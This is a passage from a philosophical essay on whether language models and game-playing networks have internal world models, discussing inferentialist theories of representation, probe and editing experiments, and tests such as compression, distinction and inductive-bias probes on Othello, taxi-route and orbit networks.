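Someone chatting with a model never sees its activations, but might read in its answer that Lisbon lies near the Atlantic and infer that the city has a port. Condition (ii) seems to hold, because the model's answers about Lisbon differ from its answers about Madrid and support different conclusions. Condition (i) is more controversial. Ruyant would call this misuse, since he thinks a language model represents appropriate text, not the world. But he also counts settled practice as a source of norms. If enough people look up facts this way and companies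 encourage them, it might become a settled practice and therefore a licensed use. Ruyant could reply that norms must also fit what a model is suited to.

Settling that dispute either way cannot establish that the network has an internal world model, because Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a table, would support the same inferences if it produced the same text.

The researcher fits the philosophers' accounts much better. In DEKI's terms, the researcher takes the activations at the word "Lisbon" to denote the city. The probe is the key, which converts the activations into a latitude. The researcher then imputes this latitude to Lisbon, perhaps wrongly.

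DEKI also explains why the probe matters. Nguyen and Frigg hold that a model exemplifies a feature only in a context that gives people access to it. A model ship exemplifies its resistance in a towing tank but not in a travel agent's window. Likewise, the activations exemplify nothing geographical until somebody has a way to read them. On this view, Gurnee and Tegmark turned the activations into a representation of the world by fitting a probe, rather than discovering a finished one.

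But researchers can do this with almost anything they can decode. Linear probes can read most of a chessboard even from an untrained network. That network's activations vary with the moves, so they support specific inferences about the board, many of them true. The untrained network therefore also represents the board for the researcher, though less faithfully. On Contessa's even more permissive account, a probe with randomly chosen weights would suffice if the researcher adopted it as an interpretation, because valid inferences need not have true conclusions.

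A network could represent the world for a researcher who draws inferences from it without having a world model itself, just as a thermometer represents the temperature for the person who reads it. But what the researcher infers would then reveal as much about the instrument the researcher built as about the network.

Inferentialist accounts also leave the network's own errors undefined. Linear probes read the Othello board poorly when squares are labelled black and white, but almost perfectly when they are labelled "mine" and "yours". For the researcher, then, the same activations can be a poor or an excellent representation of the board, depending on the labels. If a probe for black and white misreads a square, that doesn't show that the network is mistaken about the board.

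A stricter account comes from Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, a model represents a target if and only if the model has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. To be justified, an inference must meet five requirements:

- its conclusion answers a relevant question about the target
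- researchers have interpreted the model's elements appropriately
- measurements of the target have supplied the model's values
- the result follows from the model
- nothing defeats the inference

These requirements would exclude Contessa's hockey puck and the random probe. They also give control tasks a clear purpose, since a probe that does just as well on random labels gives us a good reason to reject an inference from its score. The measurement requirement is harder to apply to Llama-2, whose activations come from text rather than surveying instruments. Even if an inference were fully justified, the researcher, rather than the model, would still be drawing it.

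### Whether layers can be competent and informed

Of the three candidates, only the later layers are inside the network, so a claim about what the activations represent for the network itself depends on them. Suárez's second condition gives some support to the idea that they draw the inference, since it concerns the vehicle's structure and does not require any agent to exist. The Othello edits give some support too, because the later layers responded to an altered board with moves legal on that board, which looks a lot like drawing a new conclusion from a new premise.

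Still, calling the layers competent and informed agents is a stretch. Suárez describes competence as a practical skill that depends on the aim and context of an inquiry, and the layers are not inquiring into anything. On Contessa's account, the user must take the vehicle to denote the target. A traveller has access to both a map and a city, can tell them apart, and can blame the map when a street is missing. The later layers receive activations but never the board, so they cannot compare the two or take one to stand for the other. Training does compare the network's predictions with real moves, but it is an outside process that adjusts the layers, and the layers make no such comparison when they process a game.

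In *Models and Representation*, Hughes says that a model has an internal dynamic that lets people demonstrate conclusions with it. The later layers fit this description well, since they turn a board into a set of legal moves, much as the gears of an orrery turn today's planetary positions into tomorrow's. They are therefore part of the vehicle rather than its user. Of Hughes's three steps, they carry out only something like the demonstration. Nothing in the network corresponds to a person who decides what the discs denote or applies the result to a real board.

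One could respond by dropping the agent and saying that the history of training determines the vehicle's target. This is a reasonable theory, but it is no longer Suárez's, and it needs an account of what it means for a network to exploit a structure. An inferentialist who keeps the agent must still say who uses the map in a rat's brain, since the neurons that respond to it are not competent and informed agents either.

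The obvious agent is the whole rat, which can run into a wall where its map has a corridor and then correct the map. By analogy, the best candidate in a language model may be the whole system, at least when it can act and observe the results. A model that plans a route can check it with a mapping service and change the plan, whereas a network that makes a single prediction about an Othello game has nothing to compare that prediction with. The case for an inferentialist reading is therefore stronger for such agents than for the game-playing networks that have supplied the clearest evidence from probes and edits.

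### Brandom and the practice of giving reasons

Another theory called inferentialism, the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory of what gives sentences their meaning, often comes up in discussions of language models. Brandom holds that sentences have their meanings because of the inferences that speakers treat as good when they give one another reasons and ask for them. This reverses the traditional explanation, on which we can infer that Rex is an animal from the fact that Rex is a dog because "dog" refers to dogs and "animal" refers to animals. A speaker who asserts something is committed to it, and others may challenge that commitment. Speakers keep track of what each of them has committed to and is entitled to say, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

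Suárez, by contrast, assumes that there are agents who can already reason, and asks what makes a map or an equation represent something. The two theories can be combined. Khalifa and colleagues draw on Brandom's work to explain scientific representation without relying on denotation or force. Critics suspect that the explanation still relies on these notions implicitly, for example when it requires researchers to interpret a model's elements "appropriately".

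Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than rival theories do. If meaning consisted of truth conditions, they say, the models' output would be meaningless, because models produce sentences without regard to those conditions. They find that conclusion counterintuitive. Brandom's theory avoids this conclusion because it does not start from reference to the world, and they think it also avoids difficult questions about whether models have intentions. They find a role for norms in the training stage where people rank a model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. They admit that Brandom's philosophical commitments are in tension with networks that compute with lists of numbers.

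*Asymmetric Communication* uses Brandom to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. On this view, language models undertake no commitments and keep no score of anyone else's, so their output has standing only when people take it up and assess it. Greater capability would not change this, because the criterion concerns a participant's position in a practice, not its behaviour. To count as a participant, a system would have to be open to challenge and sanction, and bear the consequences of losing its entitlements. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in that position.

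The training that Arai and Tsugawa describe seems to support the critics at least as well as it supports their own view. People assess the model's answers, but the model does not hold people to account, and the practice Brandom describes requires assessment in both directions. Arai and Tsugawa's argument that the output has meaning could still hold, since a sentence might get its meaning from the human practice that the model's text becomes part of.

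Neither argument counts against the probes and edits. When Arai and Tsugawa call language models anti-representationalist, they are rejecting representation as the explanation of meaning. A network's activations could still track an Othello board, just as a person's brain tracks the position of a cup even if the person's words get their meaning from a social practice. No probe result could satisfy a criterion that depends on a system's position in a practice, so even an accurate internal world model would not make a language model a participant in Brandom's sense.

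## Tests of the inferences that a world model should support

Anyone can check a network's predictions without looking at its activations. If the network has a model of some domain, histories that lead to the same state should also lead to the same predictions, because what can happen next depends only on the state. Histories that lead to different states should lead to different predictions wherever the difference affects what can happen next. The model should also help with new questions, just as a street map drawn for drivers can show which of two churches is further north.

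### Telling states apart by what can follow

Researchers often test predictions by counting how many of a network's next moves are legal. The walker on five positions shows what this can miss. The legal next moves sort the five positions into just three classes, because they are the same at positions 2, 3 and 4. Continuations of two moves separate all five:

| Position | left | right | left, left | right, right |
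|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | illegal | legal | illegal | legal |
| 2 | legal | legal | illegal | legal |
| 3 | legal | legal | legal | legal |
| 4 | legal | legal | legal | illegal |
| 5 | legal | illegal | legal | illegal |

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that legal continuations are enough to determine the states of the smallest machine that follows a set of rules. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If there are finitely many classes of equivalent histories, the smallest machine has exactly one state for each class. For any two of its states, at least one continuation is legal from one but not the other, although that continuation may be long. A state is then just a set of facts about what may follow, which should fit an inferentialist view of representation.

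If a network listed the legal next moves correctly after every possible history, it would also be right about all longer continuations, since these are chains of next moves. But a network can be right almost every time and still have no information about the state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

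### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues turn the theorem into measures. In their terms, a network accepts a continuation after a given history if it gives every move in the continuation a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01. Their compression measure tests whether the network treats histories that lead to the same state alike:

1. Pick a state at random and find two different histories that lead to it.
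2. Generate 30 continuations that the network accepts after one of the histories.
3. Check whether the network also accepts them after the other history.
4. Score the pair 1 if it accepts all 30, and 0 if it rejects even one.

The distinction measures start from two different states, q₁ and q₂, and a history that leads to each. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. For positions 3 and 2 of the walker, B includes "left, left" and "stay, left, left". Let B′ be the network's version of this set, the shortest continuations that it accepts after the history for q₁ but not after the history for q₂. Then

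recall = the share of B that the network accepts only after the history for q₁
precision = the share of B′ that is legal only from q₁

The random disc-dropper has a recall of zero, because it accepts the same continuations after every history.

### Taxi routes and Othello games

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence names a starting point and a destination, then lists compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides, and another from random walks through the streets. Both scored highly on the usual tests. Their most probable next turn was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and linear probes found the current intersection in 91 per cent of cases for the shortest-route network and 99 per cent for the random-walk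 network. On new trips, 97 per cent of the shortest-route network's routes were the shortest possible.

The researchers also tested the two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained, one on random legal games and one on human games. Finally, they added detours to the street routes. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one and let it continue from there. They closed no streets, and the destination was always reachable.

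| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Human Othello games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Random Othello games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With 1 per cent detours, only 69 per cent of the shortest routes were valid. These routes have about 38 turns on average, so roughly two-thirds of them would contain no detour. Nearly every route with even one detour must therefore have failed.

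The network trained on random walks was larger than the one trained on shortest routes and had about 40 times as many training tokens, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. A third network, as large as the random-walk one, was trained on 1.7 billion tokens of shortest routes with simulated traffic, and its compression score was only 0.05.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The map for the random-walk network contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass above others. As a control, they randomly changed directions in correct routes so that the share of invalid routes matched the network's. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to Manhattan, which suggests that the network's errors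 were not just occasional slips. Yet the random-walk network handled detours almost perfectly, so a badly distorted map can still be good enough for driving.

### What a low score can mean

The scores depend heavily on the threshold. As it falls from one in ten to one in a million, the random-walk network's compression rises from 0.16 to 0.99, while its recall falls from 1.00 to 0.11. At one in ten thousand, the network scores 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for precision and 0.97 for recall. I would describe this as a mostly coherent model with gaps, whereas Vafa and colleagues conclude that every taxi network is incoherent at every threshold.

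A network can also give a move a low probability without having classified it as illegal. A driver who always takes the shortest route would never choose most of the legal turns, so a network that predicts this driver well should give those turns very little probability. This lowers distinction recall for the shortest-route network. But it does not explain the poor compression, because the shortest route from an intersection doesn't depend on how the driver got there.

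Even compression is a doubtful requirement for a network trained on human games. Karvonen's chess network tracked the players' skill, which can be inferred from the history of moves but not from the board alone. A good predictor of human moves should therefore sometimes make different predictions for the same board. The detours are better evidence here, since an illegal move is a bad prediction for players of any strength. The comparison is still not quite fair, because the network trained on human Othello games had far fewer games to learn from.

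Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by calling a network sound only if its chosen move is legal after every legal history. They look for counterexamples using an opponent that plays White and always chooses the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 chess networks they tested was sound, although the best made legal moves up to 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary test games. A network trained on 10 million random games eventually made an illegal move in 97 per cent of its games against this opponent.

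A network trained on 16 million human games did so in fewer than 40 per cent of games when the openings came from its training data, but in 86 per cent when each game began with 60 random moves. The network therefore depended heavily on familiar positions. But it did no worse than the network trained on random games, so the advantage of random training data in Othello may not extend to chess.

Soundness is a very strict standard, because a search for the worst case can find errors in a network that is right nearly everywhere. On the similarity account, such a network could still have a good model of chess. The random openings are more informative about whether it does, because nobody chose them to expose errors.

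### Learning a new question from a hundred examples

All these tests use the task the network was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether the network can apply its model to a new task. They start from the fact that any learner has to go beyond its examples, and that how it does so reveals its assumptions, which machine-learning researchers call its inductive bias. A learner with a model of the walker should assume that a new quantity depends on the walker's position, not on incidental details of the walker's history.

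Their inductive bias probe works like this:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 histories, each with the label of the state it leads to, and train the network further on these examples.
3. Use the network to predict labels for new histories.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Let φ(x) be the state that history x leads to, and let m(x) be the network's predicted label. The two measures are

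respecting state: P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))
distinguishing state: 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Two different states get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner would score only 0.5 on the second measure. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They applied the probe to Othello and to a walker on five positions. In the table, "untrained" networks learned only from the 100 examples, while "trained" ones had first learned to predict moves. Unlike transformers, LSTM and Mamba-2 networks carry a running summary from one move to the next.

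| Network | Walker, respecting | Walker, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

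Every trained network made only legal moves for the walker, but the transformer's predictions often differed between histories that ended at the same position. In Othello, training on 20 million games did not make the transformer better at giving similar predictions for games that reached the same board, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing different boards.

The untrained transformer's high score for respecting the board is probably less impressive than it seems. Two histories that lead to the same board must have filled the same squares, so a learner that considers only which squares are full will always treat them alike, even if it has no information about colours.

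The measure of distinguishing has a different problem, which is that it can penalise a network for having a good model. Someone who knew that the walker's positions form a row might reasonably expect neighbouring positions to have similar labels, and someone who knew Othello might expect the same of boards that differ by one disc. The labels are random, so both would lose points for giving similar predictions for different states. The measure tests whether a network keeps states separate, but a domain's structure also includes the relations between its states.

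### Enough of the board to find legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping together boards with the same legal moves. To test this, they calculated the distinguishing score separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The trained transformer scored 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the rest. The gap also appeared for the walker, whose five positions fall into the three classes described above, and was statistically significant for every type of network. They also trained a Mamba network further to output the whole board. The board was often wrong, but it frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

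This is good evidence that the transformer tends to retain only the legal moves, but not that it retains nothing else. A network that kept only the legal moves would score close to 0 for boards that share them, whereas the transformer scored 0.46. Linear probes on a similar network also recovered almost the whole board, including many squares that make no difference to the next move.

The same paper contains evidence that learning to predict moves does help with new questions about the board. The researchers trained networks to judge which colour had more discs after each move. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that had not. The figures were 96.5 and 85.5 per cent when the question was whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board.

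Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better inductive bias scores also did better on such questions. They combine the two scores by dividing the score for respecting state by 1 minus the score for distinguishing state, and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 without giving their signs. But in the paper's own tables, the combined score correlates negatively with accuracy on the three board questions they tried, at about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 across the ten networks. One untrained network with an extreme score strongly influences these figures, but they stay negative without it. The probe therefore doesn't seem to predict which networks will be useful for new tasks, at least when researchers combine its two scores in this way.

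### A network trained on orbits

The best-known experiment in the paper concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (weights) on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as lists of coordinates. Its predictions of positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would give an R² of about 0.998, but the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from doing that.

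They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. The predictions were poor, even after it had seen examples from the same orbits. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions followed. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. As a check, they gave a very simple learner the true positions, velocities and masses, and the same search on its predictions found Newton's law every time.

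I think Vafa and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. All five samples came from the predictions of a single network, and a fixed network computes one function. If random samples of that function's output produce five unrelated formulas, the most likely explanation is that no short formula fits the function and the search is fitting noise. The experiment does show that the predicted forces don't follow Newton's law.

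The task was also rather unfair, because a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so m₁ is almost impossible to infer from the coordinates. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their motion, the formula was still wrong.

### Kepler's model and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that these failures came from particular choices in training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it never fully learned this. A linear probe could recover a bin's position from its vector with an R² of only 0.86, so the vectors were a poor basis for calculating distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave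 their own networks coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate.

They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network was better at predicting positions far ahead.

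A little mathematics explains why two positions have this effect. If rₜ is the planet's position at step t, Δt is the time between steps and aₜ is the acceleration, then

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ(Δt)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. To predict accurately from two positions, the network must also compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. That quantity is very close to the force itself, so the task nearly guarantees the probe's success. The method also requires every sun in the data to have the same mass. With suns of different masses, as in Vafa and colleagues' data, two positions would not determine the next one.

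In their reply, Liu and colleagues explain convincingly why the original network might have failed, but they don't repeat the original test. They show that a probe can read the force from the activations, which doesn't establish that the network would apply the force to a new question after a few examples.

Liu and colleagues call Kepler's geometry a world model, but add that scientific understanding requires finding the mechanism as well as predicting accurately. For a single planet and a fixed sun, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give the same orbits, so accuracy on ordinary orbits can't distinguish them. An ellipse also supports many correct inferences, such as how close the planet will come to the sun. I would therefore count it as a world model of the orbit, close to an orrery on Andreas's scale.

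The two models would make different predictions if something disturbed the orbit, such as a passing star that knocked the planet off course. Newton's law would need only the planet's new position and velocity. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from the old and new orbits, and its predictions would probably be wrong until the old points had dropped out. Neither paper reports trying this test, which would be the equivalent of a detour for a taxi.

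### Having a model and failing to use it

A network that fails after further training may lack a world model, or it may have one that the new training did not use. The Othello results favour the second explanation. The network trained on random games scored almost perfectly on compression and distinction, and editing the board in its activations changed its moves accordingly. A similar network then did badly on the inductive bias probe. It seems very likely that such a network represents the board, and 100 examples were probably too few to connect the board to an arbitrary new label.

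Vafa and colleagues could reply that this distinction doesn't matter for their purpose. They define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes in data and returns a way of making predictions, so their question is how the algorithm generalises. A scientist who hopes to discover something with a network trained on orbits needs a model that affects what the network does next. But the result is then about a network together with a training method and a number of examples, and it does not settle what the activations represent.

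The evidence of absence is stronger for the orbit network. Its vectors represented coordinates poorly, and nobody has found Newton's force in its activations. But Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the missing force may have more to do with how the network received its data than with any general limit on transformers.

### Tests on frontier models

The largest of these purpose-built networks has 1.5 billion parameters, and each learned from a single kind of sequence. Their failures don't establish a limit on what frontier models can do, because frontier models train on far more varied data and can write out intermediate steps before they answer.

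Vafa and colleagues included some general-purpose models in both papers. In 2024 they gave language models statements about where three people were sitting and asked whether a further statement was possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21. The scoring was strict, however, because the researchers compared answers to five statements for each pair of histories and counted any disagreement as a failure. A model that made random errors on 15 per cent of its answers would score about 0.23.

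In a 2025 test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, but were not told that it was a force. They had to predict its size at the other moments, and mostly did so badly. Because the sun was at the origin, they only had to find that the unknown quantity multiplied by the squared distance from the origin was constant. The training data of all three models contained a great deal about Newton's law of gravitation, so this is a clear case of failing to apply knowledge of the law rather than lacking it.

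More recent tests have focused on whether models can track a changing state. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, explicit rules and a list of events, and asked for the whole final grid. The events included moving objects until they hit an obstacle and growing a connected patch by one layer. The models could reason at length but could not use tools. GPT-5.6 Sol got every cell right in 95 per cent of cases after one event and in 13 per cent after 64 events.

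This steep decline could occur even in a model that grasps the rules well. If errors were independent, a model that handled each event correctly 97 per cent of the time would get about 14 per cent of grids right after 64 events. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's incorrect grids after 16 events had at most five wrong cells. Xu and colleagues also found that every model sometimes failed on part of a list but succeeded on a longer part of the same list in a separate attempt. A model that had misunderstood the rules would rarely do that. With a tool for running code, the models could presumably write a short simulator and avoid most of these slips.

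Other tests suggest that models are better at predicting the visible result of an action than the full underlying state. In *EnvSimBench* (2026), models received a state, an action and the code for that action. When the action changed the state, GPT-5.4 predicted the immediate feedback correctly 75.7 per cent of the time, but the new state only 22.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 had to answer without reasoning first, which makes the task much harder. In *World Agent* (2026), eight models had to keep a simulated world running as events accumulated. Their scores fell as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and all eight were weakest at checking what caused what.

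*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) takes a more direct approach by having models write a world model as a program with explicit states, actions and transitions. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did this for several games. The researchers checked that each program could run and was internally consistent, then compared it with a reference version of the game for up to three moves from the starting state. Such a program is a representation that people can inspect and correct, but they can infer little from its accuracy about the activations of the model that wrote it.

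### Which inferences to require

Suárez's second condition requires a representation to support specific inferences, but those inferences need not be true. This gives an inferentialist a reason to care more about consistency than about accuracy. If a map shows a bridge in the wrong place, a driver who relies on it will give the same wrong answer about where to cross the river, whichever road he took to get there. If his answer changes with the road, no single map can explain his answers. I would therefore insist most on the inference that histories leading to the same state should be treated alike. The test has to allow for random errors, as Vafa and colleagues did with their corrupted routes, and for cases where the history matters for another reason, such as what it shows about the players' skill.

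I would also require the inferences to hold in unfamiliar states that legal moves can reach. On familiar routes, a network can succeed by continuing the way such routes usually do, and a single detour is enough to expose this. The taxi network trained on random walks and the Othello network trained on random games pass this test, but the networks trained on shortest routes and human Othello games fail it.

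Requiring a model to learn an arbitrary new label from 100 examples seems too strict. People who know a city well enough to drive around it may still be slow to learn which postal district each street belongs to. Passing this test would be good evidence of a world model, but failing it is weak evidence against one. A more reasonable test is whether training on one task makes other questions about the same state easier to learn, as it did for the Othello networks.

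A network has a model of how its world works only if it can predict what would happen under a different sun or after a collision. Newton's law supports such inferences, unlike a fitted ellipse. The weaker claim that a network represents where a planet is doesn't require these inferences.

None of these requirements is enough to support a claim about activations, because a large enough look-up table, like Ned Block's, could give consistent answers for every history and every detour.

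## Whether the network uses the structure that researchers find

A world model explains what a network does only if the network uses the structure that researchers find in it. A network's activations could closely match a map or a board while its answers depended on something else. Ned Block's look-up table is the opposite case, since it would give the right answers without any internal state that tracks the world.

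### Why philosophers add use to correspondence

The philosopher William Ramsey has asked what calling a state a representation explains that calling it a cause does not. In a doorbell, the current in the wire carries information about whether somebody is pressing the button, and it makes the bell ring. But the causal chain from button to bell fully explains the ringing, so calling the current a representation adds nothing. Ramsey thinks the same is true of many of the "detectors" that cognitive scientists describe, such as neurons that fire when a certain feature is present. He has made a similar complaint about neural networks, where researchers call almost any state between input and output a representation. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes him calling this "an utterly vacuous outlook".

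If a hiker reaches a hut by following a map, part of the explanation is that the map matches the terrain. A map with its paths in the wrong places would have led the hiker astray. According to Artiga, the concept of structural representation is meant to pick out processes that are hard to explain without representations.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that a structural match counts as representation only if the system exploits it. In his example, neurons differ slightly in colour, and there may be a way to pair the neurons in your brain with the objects in your kitchen so that darker neurons go with heavier objects. Nothing in your brain responds to the colour of neurons, so the colours do not represent the weights. On his view, representations are internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation or structural correspondence, and that interact in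 internal processes which help the system perform a task.

The best-known example of an exploited correspondence is in the rat's hippocampus. Each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a particular familiar location. Cells for neighbouring locations excite one another strongly and so tend to fire together, so the links between cells match the layout of the places. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain can run this network separately from the rat's current movements and use the links to find the shortest way to a goal. If these models are right, the rat reaches its goal partly because the links match the layout.

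Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski make the idea of exploitation more precise in *Structural representations*. They start from James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if, in suitable circumstances, changing X alone would change Y. Here X is the degree of structural similarity between a vehicle and its target, and Y is the degree of success at some task. The system exploits the similarity if raising X would raise Y and lowering X would lower Y. For the rat, Y could be how often it finds food in a maze without landmarks. The relation needs to hold only within a certain range of similarity, since an extremely detailed map would take too long to use.

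Gładziejewski and Miłkowski deny that the similarity between a rat's internal map and a maze is just a property of the vehicle, which here is the map in the rat's brain. A variation on their example supports them. An experimenter can lower the similarity without touching the rat's brain, by moving the walls of the maze. If the rat then does worse with the same map in its head, the map alone cannot explain the difference.

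### Criteria for language models

Probes detect correlation and not use, which *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a general problem for the method. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria that address it. They concern whether a pattern of activations represents some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun:

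- information: the activations carry information about the property
- use: the system uses this information to perform its task
- misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong

She treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition. The first is easy to test because it requires only a probe that succeeds on held-out inputs. The second requires an erasure test, like the one for verb agreement, that reduces the information about the property and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged.

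Nobody knows how a network's later layers detect a property, so an edit could hide the property from one probe and still leave it available to those layers. Harding therefore requires the edit to reduce the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. As a first approximation, she suggests that these are the smallest linear probes that successfully detect the property.

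The other difficulty is that the same activations carry information about many properties. Suppose a network has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". Its activations may encode which nouns are plural and which noun is the subject. If an edit meant to erase the information about plurals also damages the information about the subject, the network will do worse, but this does not show that it was using the information about plurals.

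The misrepresentation criterion is meant to help explain failures. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to activations that represent "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, editing those activations to represent "waltzes" as a noun should correct the error. Yetman leaves the criterion out on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its own account of belief.

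Harding's criteria suit a property such as number, but a map or a colour space consists of relations among many activation patterns. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks two questions about such structures:

- causal sensitivity: does later processing respond to the relations among the activations?
- success relevance: does the system's success depend on how closely those relations match the target?

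The colours of neurons fail the first test. To show why the second test is also necessary, Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its patterns of activity, the asteroids don't affect whether the frog catches a fly.

A language model has plenty of room for structure that it doesn't use. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory distinguishes between the ways a medium can vary and the variations that matter to the operations performed on it. We can keep adding dimensions to the medium without adding any operations that use them. A layer with thousands of activations could therefore contain a very good map that has no effect on the output.

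### Moving a city in the activations

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether language models use the locations that probes can read. They trained probes to predict a city's coordinates from the activations of GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. They then edited the activations in small steps to move the probe's prediction towards or away from the city's true location.

In their most direct experiment, Chen and colleagues had GPT-Neo complete sentences that named a city and continued "is located in the country of". They edited the activations for the city's name in the twelfth layer and let the later layers run as usual. Editing for 80 steps towards the city's true location raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while 80 steps away from it lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They suggest that the improvement was small because the network was already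 close to the best it could do. They conclude that language models learn an internal model of space and use it.

That explanation is not very convincing. If a fall of 50 points left accuracy near zero, the network must have been wrong about half the time before the fall. Some of its mistakes may have had nothing to do with geography. But if it worked out the country from the location, a more accurate location should have corrected more than about one mistake in 280.

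The collapse in the other direction is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the simplest case, a linear probe that minimises squared error, each step changes the probe's error by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 5 per cent, 80 steps towards the true location shrink the error to less than 2 per cent of its original size, whereas 80 steps away make it about 50 times as large. A city that the probe had placed 5 degrees too far north would end up 250 degrees too far north, even though the North Pole is only 90 degrees from the equator. The probe's reading of the edited activations would not correspond to any place on Earth, and many other changes of that size might also have ruined the output. A comparison with equally large random edits would help, but Chen and colleagues report none for this experiment.

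In another experiment, they did compare their edits with random noise, which had no effect. They trained a separate classifier to predict the country from the network's last layer. When they edited the activations for Tokyo to match the location of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. General damage to the network would not explain such a specific pattern. But the shift was too small to change the classifier's answer, perhaps because the network also encodes that Tokyo is in Japan in a way the edit did not affect. And since the researchers built the classifier, the result shows that the edited location reaches the last layer, but not that the network would use it when producing text.

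Williams points out that Chen and colleagues edited only one candidate structure. To find out which correspondence matters, researchers would have to compare edits that improve the match with real geography against edits that improve the match with something else, such as which place names occur together in text. They would also have to decide what counts as success for a network trained only to predict text.

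### Adding "capital of"

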